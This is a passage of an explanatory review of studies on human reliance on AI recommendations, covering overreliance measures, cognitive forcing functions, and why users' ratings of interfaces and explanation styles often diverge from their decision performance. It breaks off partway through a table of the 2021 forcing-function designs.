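# When people prefer the AI interface that helps them less: ratings and performance in AI-assisted decisions

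## What these experiments measure

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Some doctors work this way with diagnostic software, and some loan officers with credit models. The recommendation is sometimes wrong, so much of the person's value lies in catching errors, and researchers have tested many interfaces meant to help people do this. They judge an interface by how well people decide with it and how people rate it afterwards. In some experiments, the interface that best protects people against wrong advice gets lower ratings. This is called a preference–performance dissociation (the gap, for short), a term from older usability research.

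In an invented but typical trial, a participant sees a photograph of a small brown bird, a list of ten species, and the AI's recommendation, song sparrow. The AI explains that the bird has a streaked breast with a dark spot in the middle. The bird is actually a savannah sparrow, which can have the same spot but can be identified here by the yellow above its eye. The participant picks a species. After a dozen photographs, the participant rates their agreement with statements about trust, difficulty and similar topics on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers know the right answer every time, and sometimes they have planted the AI's errors. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments of this general kind and found that seven used a simulated AI.

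### Scoring the decisions

Overreliance means following a wrong recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured it as the share of wrong recommendations that participants followed. Underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation, measured as the share of correct recommendations that people reject. Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and accuracy on wrong advice is the share that are correct when the AI is wrong.

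Suppose a participant judges twelve photographs with each of two designs, and the AI is right on nine and wrong on three. Design A, which researchers call simple explainable AI, immediately shows the recommendation and its explanation and requires no further step. Design B requires the participant to name a species before seeing the recommendation.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, participant accepts (correct) | 8 | 7 |
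| AI right, participant rejects (incorrect) | 1 | 2 |
| AI wrong, participant accepts (incorrect) | 2 | 1 |
| AI wrong, participant finds the right answer | 0 | 1 |
| AI wrong, participant picks another wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
| **Overreliance** | 2/3 = 67% | 1/3 = 33% |
| **Underreliance** | 1/9 = 11% | 2/9 = 22% |
| **Accuracy on wrong advice** | 0/3 = 0% | 1/3 = 33% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 8/12 = 67% | 8/12 = 67% |

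Design B halves overreliance and leaves overall accuracy exactly where it was. The participant caught one of the AI's errors and threw away one good recommendation. In general, if *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *U* the underreliance and *W* the accuracy on wrong advice, then

overall accuracy = *p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)*W*.

When *p* is three quarters, a point of extra underreliance lowers overall accuracy three times as much as a point of accuracy on wrong advice raises it, so an 11-point rise in underreliance cancels a 33-point rise in accuracy on wrong advice. Even if underreliance had not changed, the 33-point gain would have added only about 8 points to overall accuracy, which a small experiment can easily miss. The same gain adds less when the AI is more accurate, and would add less than 2 points if the AI were right 95% of the time.

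The row for "another wrong answer" is there because a participant can rightly reject the AI's answer, "song sparrow", and still choose another wrong species. Accuracy on wrong advice can therefore be lower than 100% minus the overreliance rate. So Buçinca and colleagues counted three outcomes when the AI was wrong: the participant followed it, made a different error, or got the answer right.

A participant who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored 75% overall, better than with either design, so it is not obvious that every act of overreliance is a mistake in the ordinary sense. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, distinguishes two ways to define overreliance. An outcome-graded definition depends on whether the accepted advice was right. A strategy-graded one depends on whether the AI could be expected to do better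 than the person on that kind of task. Suppose a person is usually right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. If the person is unsure and follows the AI into one of its rare errors, they have overrelied by the outcome-graded definition but behaved sensibly by the strategy-graded one. Most experiments grade by outcome, so their overreliance figures count the AI errors people accepted and are little guide to whether those people were careless.

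A combined score can also make explanations seem to help people spot an AI's errors when there is no evidence that they do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) used a single score for how often people accepted right advice and overrode wrong advice. Adding plain-language explanations raised that score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

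Published figures for overreliance are not always comparable, because researchers use different denominators. One formula that Raees and Papangelis give counts only the cases where a person gave up a correct first answer for a wrong recommendation, and divides by all cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Design B collects first answers, so the formula applies to it. Suppose the participant at first disagreed with the AI on eight photographs. The AI was right on five of these, and the participant switched to its answer three times and kept their own twice. The AI was wrong on the other three, and the participant gave up a correct answer once, kept a correct answer once and kept a wrong one once. Overreliance is then 1/8, or 12.5%, whereas the simpler measure gave 33% for the same behaviour.

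Participants' first answers help show whether they relied on the AI. In the same example, the participant ended up agreeing with the AI on eight of the twelve photographs, but had already chosen the same answer on four of those. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement alone cannot distinguish relying on the AI from independently reaching the same view. Some researchers prefer the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the AI's answer (here 4/8), though this still combines good switches with bad ones. Asking for a first answer also changes the interface. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide in two or more steps, yet deciding before seeing the AI's answer is itself one of the remedies for overreliance that researchers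 want to test.

All these scores require a task with one right answer and advice that is either entirely right or entirely wrong. A language model's reply may be partly right, or may influence a decision over several turns of conversation. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at outcomes instead, such as whether the user achieved their goal.

### Making people think before they accept

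Design B contains a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medical diagnosis. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, Croskerry (2003) attributed most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to faulty thinking and proposed that clinicians learn to watch their own reasoning and interrupt it at known danger points. In *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) described forcing functions that range in strength from removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards, so that nobody can give one by mistake, to rules of the form "if this, then this", to mere nudges. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI interfaces, where the person may have to decide before seeing the recommendation, wait for it, or ask to see it.

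The usual rationale for forcing functions is the dual-process theory of thinking, which separates fast judgement by habit and rule of thumb (System 1) from slow, effortful reasoning (System 2). On this view, people seldom weigh each explanation an AI gives. Instead, they decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. A forcing function is supposed to break that habit at the moment of decision. Croskerry and colleagues write that fast thinking generally serves people well and that nobody could live without it. Critics of the theory include Wim De Neys, who in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* objects to the common assumption that intuition and deliberation each produce answers that the other cannot. This criticism matters less here because an experiment can settle whether a forcing step lowers overreliance without relying on the theory.

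In medicine the results are modest. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and estimated small improvements in diagnostic accuracy. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, found no improvement. They randomised medical professionals to solve ten written cases with or without a checklist called SLOW, whose prompts included considering the opposite and the worst case. The checklist group averaged 2.8 correct cases and the control group 3.1. Only 76 participants gave usable answers, fewer than half the number planned, and the checklist did not measurably slow participants down, so it may have prompted little extra thought. In separate interviews, though, doctors and students who tried the tool received it well, and the researchers judged that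 it had improved their thinking.

### Asking people what they think

Buçinca and colleagues used four fairly typical rating items. Participants rated, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, whether they would like to use the system frequently, trusted the AI's suggestions, found the task difficult and found the system complex. Other experimenters add an item on how helpful or useful the AI was.

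The item on frequent use is the closest of these to a forecast of adoption, which matters to designers because a safeguard protects no one if people refuse to use it. But it records only what people say they want after a short session in which mistakes usually had little consequence for them. Difficulty and complexity ratings measure how much effort and confusion people felt. A designer can't tell from them whether the effort went into checking the advice or struggling with the interface, and the two call for opposite responses. People who agree that "I found this task difficult" may also be rating the task itself, such as telling sparrows apart, rather than the interface. A helpfulness rating measures perceived benefit, and people may well feel helped by a confident wrong answer that ends a tiresome search.

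Trust is the rating most likely to reflect behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance on the AI and their tendency to follow its advice. The rating therefore accounts for about 18% (0.425 squared) of the variation between people in that tendency. Other factors account for the rest; Ibrahim and colleagues, who treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an action, mention saving time and reducing workload. Even a perfect correlation would show only how often people follow advice, while overreliance depends on which advice they follow. In the same experiment, participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported lower reliance on the AI, which is a problem for anyone who wants to maximise trust.

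On every item, the participant gives a single number for a whole run of decisions, which in the example above means nine with good advice and three with bad. Unless someone reveals the answers, the participant does not know which three had bad advice, so cannot take that into account.

### Comparing ratings with performance

There are three kinds of evidence for a gap between ratings and performance, and they support different conclusions. The most direct is a reversal between averages, where people rate design A higher but perform better with design B. A designer who went by the ratings would choose the design that helps people less.

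A negative correlation across participants means that people who give higher ratings tend to perform worse. This can happen even when two designs have the same average rating. In the following example, three people use each design, and each person's score is the number of correct answers they gave on three questions where the AI's recommendation was wrong.

| Rating given | Correct with design A | Correct with design B |
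|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

The two designs tie with an average rating of 4, and nobody in this example prefers the worse one. Yet across the six people, the correlation between rating and score is about −0.85. Sceptical people may like AI systems less and check them more, whichever design they use.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose two users of design A rate it 4 and 5 and score 0 and 1, respectively, while two users of design B rate it 2 and 3 and score 2 and 3. Within each design, the user who gives the higher rating also scores higher. Yet the correlation across all four users is −0.6, entirely because of the difference between the designs. A correlation that pools several designs is therefore hard to interpret without the average rating and score for each.

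The weakest kind of evidence is a rating that does not predict performance in either direction. Two designs may receive similar ratings even though people catch more errors with one of them, or individual ratings may show no clear relation to individual scores. Such a result can also easily occur by chance. If each person sees three wrong recommendations, there are only four possible scores, and one lucky guess moves a participant by a third of the scale. A correlation near zero may mean that ratings do not predict who catches errors, or only that three wrong recommendations were too few to detect a relationship.

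## Preference and performance in earlier usability and planning-tool studies

Before AI assistants, researchers in human–computer interaction asked whether people do their best work with the software they like best. ISO 9241-11, an international standard, divides usability into effectiveness (how completely and correctly people do a task), efficiency (mostly how long it takes them) and satisfaction. If satisfaction reliably rose and fell with the other two, researchers could use a questionnaire instead of a laboratory test to compare the usability of different software.

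In early research on mental workload, Yeh and Wickens (1988), in *Dissociation of Performance and Subjective Measures of Workload*, found that when people put more effort into a task, they performed better but also reported a heavier workload. A designer who saw only the workload reports would have thought the change was for the worse. Bailey (1993), in *Performance vs. Preference*, summarised several studies in which ratings and performance differed, and argued for treating the two separately. Later authors credit the term "preference–performance dissociation" to Andre and Wickens (1995). Their article *When Users Want What's not Best for Them* advised designers to back up preference ratings with performance data and to aim for the design that people perform best with.

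In Kissel's (1995) *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, twelve volunteers looked up customers' account numbers by typing the name on a command line, clicking through a two-level menu, or scrolling through an alphabetical list. They found the numbers fastest with the menu, but five of the twelve rated the list best. All twelve rated the command line lowest, and it also performed worst. Participants familiar with many kinds of software were more likely to give ratings that matched the performance data, so Kissel suggested recruiting experienced users when designers can collect only ratings, though a sample of twelve is weak support for that advice.

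MacLean, Barnard and Wilson (1985), in *A comparison between performance and preference trade-offs in a data entry task*, compared task times with the alternative users preferred. They concluded that designers who rely on time alone may make a system less acceptable to users without realizing it.

### What-if analysis and the illusion of control

The closest forerunner of the AI experiments is Davis and Kottemann's (1994) *User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness*, which studied what-if analysis, a common feature of spreadsheets and other decision support software. The user enters a trial decision, the program projects its consequences, and the user adjusts the decision and tries again. Participants planned production, which requires matching output to changing demand. Making too much adds storage costs, and making too little can lead to shortages, overtime or hurried hiring. Planners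 find it hard to judge their own plans because a choice that looks cheap this month may prove expensive over the year.

In the first experiment, Davis and Kottemann compared planning with what-if analysis to planning without it. The tool had no significant effect on performance, yet participants believed it was better than deciding unaided. The second compared what-if analysis to a quantitative decision rule, a formula that calculates what to do from the current figures. Participants would have saved a great deal of money by following the rule, but they had no preference between the two.

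People in the first experiment believed in a difference that their results did not show, while those in the second missed a large one. Neither result is a full reversal, in which people rate the option that helps them less more highly. Still, a company that relied on its planners' opinions could pay for a feature that does not improve plans or pass over a rule that does.

Davis and Kottemann's explanation is that what-if analysis gives users an illusion of control, so they overestimate how much it helps. The psychologist Ellen Langer introduced this idea in *The Illusion of Control* (1975), arguing that people treat chance events as if skill mattered when the situation has features of a skilled task, such as choice and active involvement. In one of Langer's experiments, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who had picked their own ticket later wanted $8.67 on average to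 sell it, while those who had been given one wanted $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

What-if analysis gives planners plenty of choice and involvement. A planner proposes a plan, sees its projected cost, changes a number and often sees the cost fall. This shows an improvement over the planner's own first attempt, but not whether the result is better than the plan they would have made without the tool. The projection may also rest on a poor forecast of demand. A formula doesn't involve the planner in this way, even when it gives better answers.

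Participants may also have already liked what-if analysis from using it elsewhere, or distrusted a rule whose workings they could not follow. Whatever the explanation, participants in the first experiment thought well of trying out one plan after another even though it takes effort, which gives reason to doubt that people mark down any interface that makes them work. They may object less to effort they direct themselves than to a step the interface imposes.

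### How often ratings and performance agree

*Measuring Usability: Preference vs. Performance* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) reviewed 57 published studies to find out how often users prefer a system they perform worse with. In about three quarters of the studies, users generally preferred the system with which they performed best. Nielsen and Levy concluded that choosing a system based on users' opinions has a reasonably good chance of success, but they urged caution because users still preferred measurably worse systems in many cases.

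Nielsen (2001), in *First Rule of Usability? Don't Listen to Users*, reports a correlation of 0.44 between performance and preference across 113 comparisons of two interfaces for the same task. Preference therefore accounts for about 19% of the variation in performance. For websites, Nielsen found a correlation of 0.53, or about 28%. These figures apply to people who have used the designs. Nielsen puts much less trust in opinions formed only by looking at them. For example, users love the idea of drop-down menus, but the menus often confuse them or take them to the wrong part of a site.

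In *Measuring Usability: Are Effectiveness, Efficiency, and Satisfaction Really Correlated?*, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) disputed that these measures are generally linked. They had 87 people solve 20 information-retrieval tasks about programming problems, and found almost no relation between how long people took and how good their solutions were. They recommended measuring effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately unless research in the particular field had shown that they go together. Of 19 experiments on complex tasks published over three years at CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference, 11 measured only one or two of the three.

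The largest of these comparisons used raw data. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, wrote to the authors of 386 papers and obtained usable data from 73 studies. The average correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction was 0.164, and between efficiency and satisfaction 0.196. A correlation of 0.164 means that satisfaction accounts for less than 3% of the variation in effectiveness. To see what this means for a single comparison, suppose that ratings and performance follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation *r*. If we pick two participants at random, the probability that the one who gives the higher rating also performs better is

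1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

With *r* = 0.164, this is about 55%, hardly better than a coin toss.

A designer is in a better position, because averaging over many users removes much of the difference between one person and another. In *Getting the Complete Picture with Usability Testing* (2006), Bailey, who had argued in 1993 for keeping preference and performance apart, describes two websites before and after a redesign. On one, the share of tasks that people completed correctly rose from 65% to 73%, and satisfaction on a standard 100-point questionnaire rose from 63 to 73. On the other, correct completion rose from 60% to 76% and satisfaction from 40 to 56. Both times, the design that people performed better with also had the higher average rating. Yet Bailey usually found no reliable correlation between satisfaction and success within a test. One typical test had 21 participants, and with so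 few, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant. A correlation as weak as the one Hornbæk and Law found would usually go undetected.

Hornbæk and Law offer two readings of their results. On the "half empty" reading, the correlations are too low for one measure to stand in for another. This also counts against methods that merge the measures into a single score, such as the one Sauro and Kindlund proposed in *A Method to Standardize Usability Metrics into a Single Score*. On the "half full" reading, the direction of the correlations is surprisingly consistent. Of the studies that measured both effectiveness and satisfaction, 86% found a positive correlation between them. In the studies with simple measures of errors and preference, people made errors about 13% of the time with the interfaces they preferred and about 18% of the time with the others. Preferred interfaces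 were also about 20% faster.

### Errors that users do not notice

Ratings can probably diverge further from performance when people don't know they have failed. Hornbæk and Law separated errors made along the way, such as taking a wrong turn in a menu, from errors in the finished result. Errors along the way had a correlation of 0.441 with efficiency, compared with only 0.155 for errors in the result. A wrong turn takes time, so the user is likely to notice it, while a mistake in the final answer may add no time. Accepting a wrong AI recommendation is an error in the result, and it is often quicker than finding the right answer.

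People's estimates of how well they did are not a reliable measure of their performance. In six of the studies, researchers recorded both how accurate participants were and how accurate they thought they were. Hornbæk and Law found an average correlation of 0.22 between the two, which was not significantly different from zero. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.23 to 0.80.

In *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, Sauro examined 19,576 task attempts from commercial and academic usability tests. Participants rated each task just after attempting it, typically for how easy it was. They failed 29% of the attempts and gave 14% of those failures the highest possible rating. Sauro says a major reason is that users do not always realise they have failed.

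In the same data, a bad rating is much more informative than a good one. Participants succeeded in 71% of all attempts. The success rate was 12 points higher (83%) among attempts with the top rating, and 49 points lower (22%) among attempts with the bottom rating. Very low ratings therefore give a designer good reason to suspect that people are failing, while very high ratings are only modest evidence that they are succeeding. Ratings usually agree with performance, so they are a sensible first guide, but the exceptions are common enough that a designer needs to measure performance too, especially where users cannot see their own mistakes.

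### Ratings during use and afterwards

When people are asked also matters. Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, had people look up answers in four ways: online with links between related items, online with keyword search, on paper with cross-references, and on paper with an index. Participants rated their confidence in each answer right after giving it. At the end, they rated each method for speed, accuracy and usability, with higher ratings being better.

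| | Online, links | Online, search | Paper, cross-references | Paper, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (seconds) | 83.3 | 106.6 | 121.3 | 104.6 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 78.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |
| Confidence during use | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Speed rating afterwards | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Usability rating afterwards | 7.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

During use, participants were most confident with the fastest method, least confident with the slowest, and equally confident with the two in between. They were also significantly more confident when their answer was correct. At the end, however, they rated the paper index far slower than online search, although the two had taken almost exactly as long. They also rated the cross-referenced paper slightly faster than the index, although it had taken them about 17 seconds longer per question. Their final ratings were closer to the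 designer's intuitive predictions of the times than to the actual times. They may have been reporting a general belief that computers are faster than paper.

The evidence is weaker for accuracy. Accuracy ratings given at the end had a correlation of −0.36 with actual accuracy, but accuracy hardly differed between the four methods, so there was little difference to detect. Participants also judged single answers during use and whole methods afterwards, so the two sets of questions differed in more than timing.

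A much larger dataset supports the same conclusion about timing. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, analysed 90 usability tests and found correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 among the usual measures when people rated each task as they finished it. With ratings of the whole test instead, the correlations with satisfaction fell to between 0.16 and 0.24, about the level Hornbæk and Law had reported. Most of the studies Hornbæk and Law collected had asked for satisfaction only once or twice per participant, which may explain much of the disagreement.

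Asking sooner does not remove the problem. Andre and Wickens reported that people can misjudge their performance even immediately after a task, and Sauro's participants gave top ratings to tasks they had just failed. Ratings at the end are also useful. Raghavan and Perlman suggest that the impression people take away from a system may predict better than their actual times whether they will buy it or use it again.

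## Two styles of explanation in a nutrition task

The older usability studies mostly compared systems that differed in many ways. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared two versions of a simulated AI that differed only in how they explained their recommendations. Participants caught more of the AI's errors with one style of explanation but preferred the other. Some of the same researchers ran the 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing.

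Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food and decided whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The AI recommended an answer for each plate and was right 75% of the time. Its six errors came at fixed points in the sequence, three in each half. Each participant saw one style of explanation for twelve plates and the other for the remaining twelve, and the researchers varied which came first.

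The researchers call the two styles inductive and deductive. The inductive style showed photographs of four plates that the AI considered similar and placed on the same side of the threshold. Participants had to work out what the plates had in common. The deductive style listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either style could expose a mistake. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the example plates did not match the photograph. An ingredient list could name avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

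### Catching errors and rating the AI

The researchers recruited 113 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid them $5 each for about ten minutes' work. They kept 102 after dropping people who failed simple checks, such as naming the colour of the sky. Of the 102, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw its recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with both styles of explanation. The table gives the results for the last group.

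| | Example plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Participants who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Participants who preferred this version | 37% | 63% |

The question had only two possible answers, so every error on a wrong recommendation came from following it. Participants followed wrong recommendations (overreliance) 37% of the time with example plates and 52% with ingredient lists, a statistically significant difference. They rejected correct ones (underreliance) 22% and 19% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per style, so the 15-point advantage of the example plates amounts to less than half an error per person.

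Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the styles. Combining the figures for right and wrong advice gives about 74% with example plates and 73% with lists. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, the lists would lead to higher accuracy once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time. The lists' three-point lead on good advice may be due to chance, but by this calculation the example plates are worth choosing when the AI errs often, or when following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

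A designer who relied on the ratings would have chosen the wrong style of explanation but would have been right to include explanations. Participants who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only recommendations (3.56 against 3.17), found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26), and made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). People without the AI were correct 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

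On average, participants preferred the lists but did worse with them when the advice was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical setup and report that the same main results were significant, but they give no figures for the repeat. With 65 people, a 63% preference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the true majority could be very small. The averages also don't show whether the people who preferred the lists were the ones who did worse with them. The participants were online workers paid a fixed fee, so they lost nothing by making mistakes.

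### Predicting the AI's answer

Many researchers who study explanations use a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will say instead of making decisions themselves. They reason that someone who can predict an AI's answers from its explanations must have understood something about how it works. Researchers also call this simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well a person can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations.

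To test whether a proxy task gives the same results as real decisions, Buçinca and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same photographs, keeping 183 of 200 participants. This time they showed the true fat content of each plate and asked, "What will the AI decide?" Participants had to judge from the explanation whether the AI had misread the plate, which no longer required any knowledge of nutrition.

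The preference reversed, with 62% of participants choosing the version with example plates when asked which they would rather use to assess the fat content of food. Participants also trusted that version more, by 3.55 to 3.40 on the five-point scale, and 58% picked it when asked directly which they trusted more. Their predictions were correct 64% of the time with both styles. When the explanations contained mistakes, accuracy fell to 40% with example plates and 41% with lists.

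A team that ran only the proxy experiment would have expected users to like the example plates and would have had no evidence that one style helped people catch more errors than the other. If it had chosen the style participants preferred, it would have picked the one that was better for catching errors, but only by luck.

Proxy tasks remain common. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify line graphs. Highlighting was supposed to mark the parts of each graph that decided the AI's answer, and it overlapped with the truly decisive part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Their ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. So even when everyone has to study the explanations,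 ratings may stop tracking performance once they contain errors, though Baer and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. Some participants predicted the AI's answers well but described the wrong pattern when asked which one the AI had used.

Large human studies are hard to run, so some researchers now have language models make the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models, while *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trained a separate model on each type of explanation to estimate how useful that type would be to people. Using models in place of people moves the test further from real decisions, because a model receives the explanation as part of its input, so its predictions don't show whether a hurried person would read it.

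Proxy tasks still suit some purposes, such as auditing. An auditor needs to know where an AI will fail, so predicting its answers is close to the real job. The nutrition experiments are evidence against using a proxy task to forecast how people will decide, or what they will like, when they are free to ignore the explanation.

### Thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues also wanted to know why people preferred the style that helped them less. They invited eleven people, mostly graduate students, to do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight of the eleven preferred the example plates, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. The researchers had expected the same preferences as in the online decision experiment, but these answers resembled those from the proxy task.

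One participant who liked the example plates felt the AI "had data backing it up". Another preferred the lists, reasoning that an AI able to recognise steak probably knew more about the fat in steak than they did.

If 37% of people preferred example plates, as in the online experiment, the probability that eight or more out of eleven would prefer them is about 2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the eleven were also younger and more educated than a typical online sample, and a researcher was watching them, so thinking aloud is only one of several plausible causes.

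There are good reasons to suspect that thinking aloud affected how people used the explanations. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that speaking one's thoughts changes them only when the instructions make people report something they would not otherwise attend to, such as an explanation they would normally skip. In *Scrutinising usability evaluation*, Hertzum, Hansen and Andersen (2009) compared silent work with two forms of thinking aloud. The strict form, which follows the classic rules for the method, had little effect except to make tasks take longer. The relaxed form common in usability tests also changed how people looked at and moved around websites, and it raised their mental workload.

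In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) asked 44 people how thinking aloud had influenced them while they researched a health topic online. Eight said it divided their attention and seven said it took extra time, but six said it made them more aware of their thinking and five said it made them more deliberate. A designer who interviews users while they work may therefore hear the preferences of users who are paying more attention than usual.

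In the think-aloud study, many participants said example plates made errors easier to identify, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw the plates. Some did not notice that the main photograph differed from the other four, and some thought it was similar enough. This suggests that people can feel good at spotting errors while missing them, but with eleven participants it is weak evidence against the 15-point advantage found online.

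### Whether effort explains the preferences

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that preferences changed because of what people have to pay attention to in each task. They draw on the psychological finding that people avoid mental effort unless motivated or forced to make it. In the proxy task, people can't do well without studying the explanations, so they prefer the style that takes less work. Participants in that task's experiment rated the lists as more mentally demanding than the example plates (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale), and 61% said the lists required more thinking.

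In the decision task, people can accept the recommendation without examining the explanation. The researchers suspect that participants who saw the lists often did this because checking the ingredients seemed like too much work, and that they followed more wrong advice as a result. They also suggest that an explanation that seems to require more thought may make the AI look more competent. On this account, thinking aloud works like a cognitive forcing function because it makes people examine the explanation, and they then prefer the easier style, as in the proxy task.

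The account fits all three studies, but the researchers asked for ratings of mental demand only in the proxy experiment. They did not measure whether people making decisions found the lists harder or skipped them. The account also does not support the view that people dislike whatever makes them think. By the available ratings, the example plates were less demanding than the lists, and people caught more errors with them. If people simply preferred the easier style, they should have preferred the example plates in the decision experiment too, but they did not.

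Alternatively, people may have trusted the AI less with example plates because they noticed more of its errors. Both versions were equally accurate, but a mistake is easy to see when four photographs of fries appear beside a plate of churros. The lower trust would then result from people's better performance and have little to do with effort. In the think-aloud study, participants forgave errors that seemed reasonable for an AI and lost more trust over errors that seemed inconsistent, which suggests that noticing an error can lower a rating. Researchers could test this by comparing trust after errors that people caught with trust after errors they missed.

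A later study gives further reason to doubt that inattention is the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while judging either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or someone's profession from an online biography. One style of explanation showed how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, contributed to the AI's prediction. The other showed two similar cases, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

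The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases. Participants got about 71% right with examples in both tasks, compared with 61% and 64% with features. When the AI was wrong, features made people less accurate than they had been on their own, while examples did not. Yet eleven participants preferred features, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred features had performed better with examples. Preferences were evenly split, so the group as a whole did not favor the less helpful style, and the sample was small and mostly experienced with machine learning. But the results include a count of individuals who preferred the style that helped them less, which the nutrition averages lack.

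These participants were thinking aloud, so they were probably paying more attention than usual, but they still overrelied on the AI when they saw features. In ten cases in the biography task, a participant who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing features. In four of those cases, the participant disagreed with the explanation but followed the AI anyway. The examples gave people a clearer reason to override the AI. When the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, most participants who already doubted its answer were eager to reject that answer.

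Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have found the examples more demanding than the features, whereas participants in the nutrition proxy task found examples less demanding than lists. So the effort that examples require varies, and they do not always protect people from wrong AI advice. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a stock-market experiment by Cau and colleagues in which people followed a confident but wrong AI more often with examples than with features or rules. A designer choosing between styles would do better to ask whether an explanation looks different when the AI is wrong, and whether users notice.

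## Forcing people to think before accepting AI advice on meals

People can catch an AI's error from its explanation only if they examine the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues kept the explanation the same but varied when people saw it or what they had to do to see it. The experiment provides good evidence that these changes protect people from wrong advice. It provides much weaker evidence that people dislike the interfaces that protect them best, though researchers often cite it for that claim.

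The researchers expected ratings and performance to conflict, partly because Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) had found that students learned more from demanding, active lessons but believed they learned more from passive ones.

### Replacing an ingredient

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to cut its carbohydrates without changing the flavour much. They chose one of about ten listed ingredients to remove, then one of about ten listed replacements. A fully correct answer required removing the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picking the best replacement. Someone guessing at random would choose the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get the whole answer right about 1% of the time.

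The researchers used a database of the flavour molecules in 936 ingredients to measure flavour similarity, which they defined as the number of molecules two ingredients share divided by the number of different molecules in the two combined. They then ranked the replacements by the harmonic mean of flavour similarity (*a*) and the percentage cut in carbohydrates (*b*), 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is high only when both figures are high. A replacement that cut carbohydrates by 90% but had a flavour similarity of 10% would score 18%, while one with 50% on both would score 50%. Nobody can work this out by looking at a plate, so the choice of which ingredient to remove is a fairer test of a participant's own judgement.

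The simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the high-carbohydrate ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest, which was low in carbohydrates anyway. For instance, it might have overlooked the rice and suggested replacing the carrots. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive participant could notice that the most important one was missing. It also gave the four best replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each.

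The researchers compared six designs:

| Design | How the AI's help appeared |
|---|---|
| No AI | Not at all |
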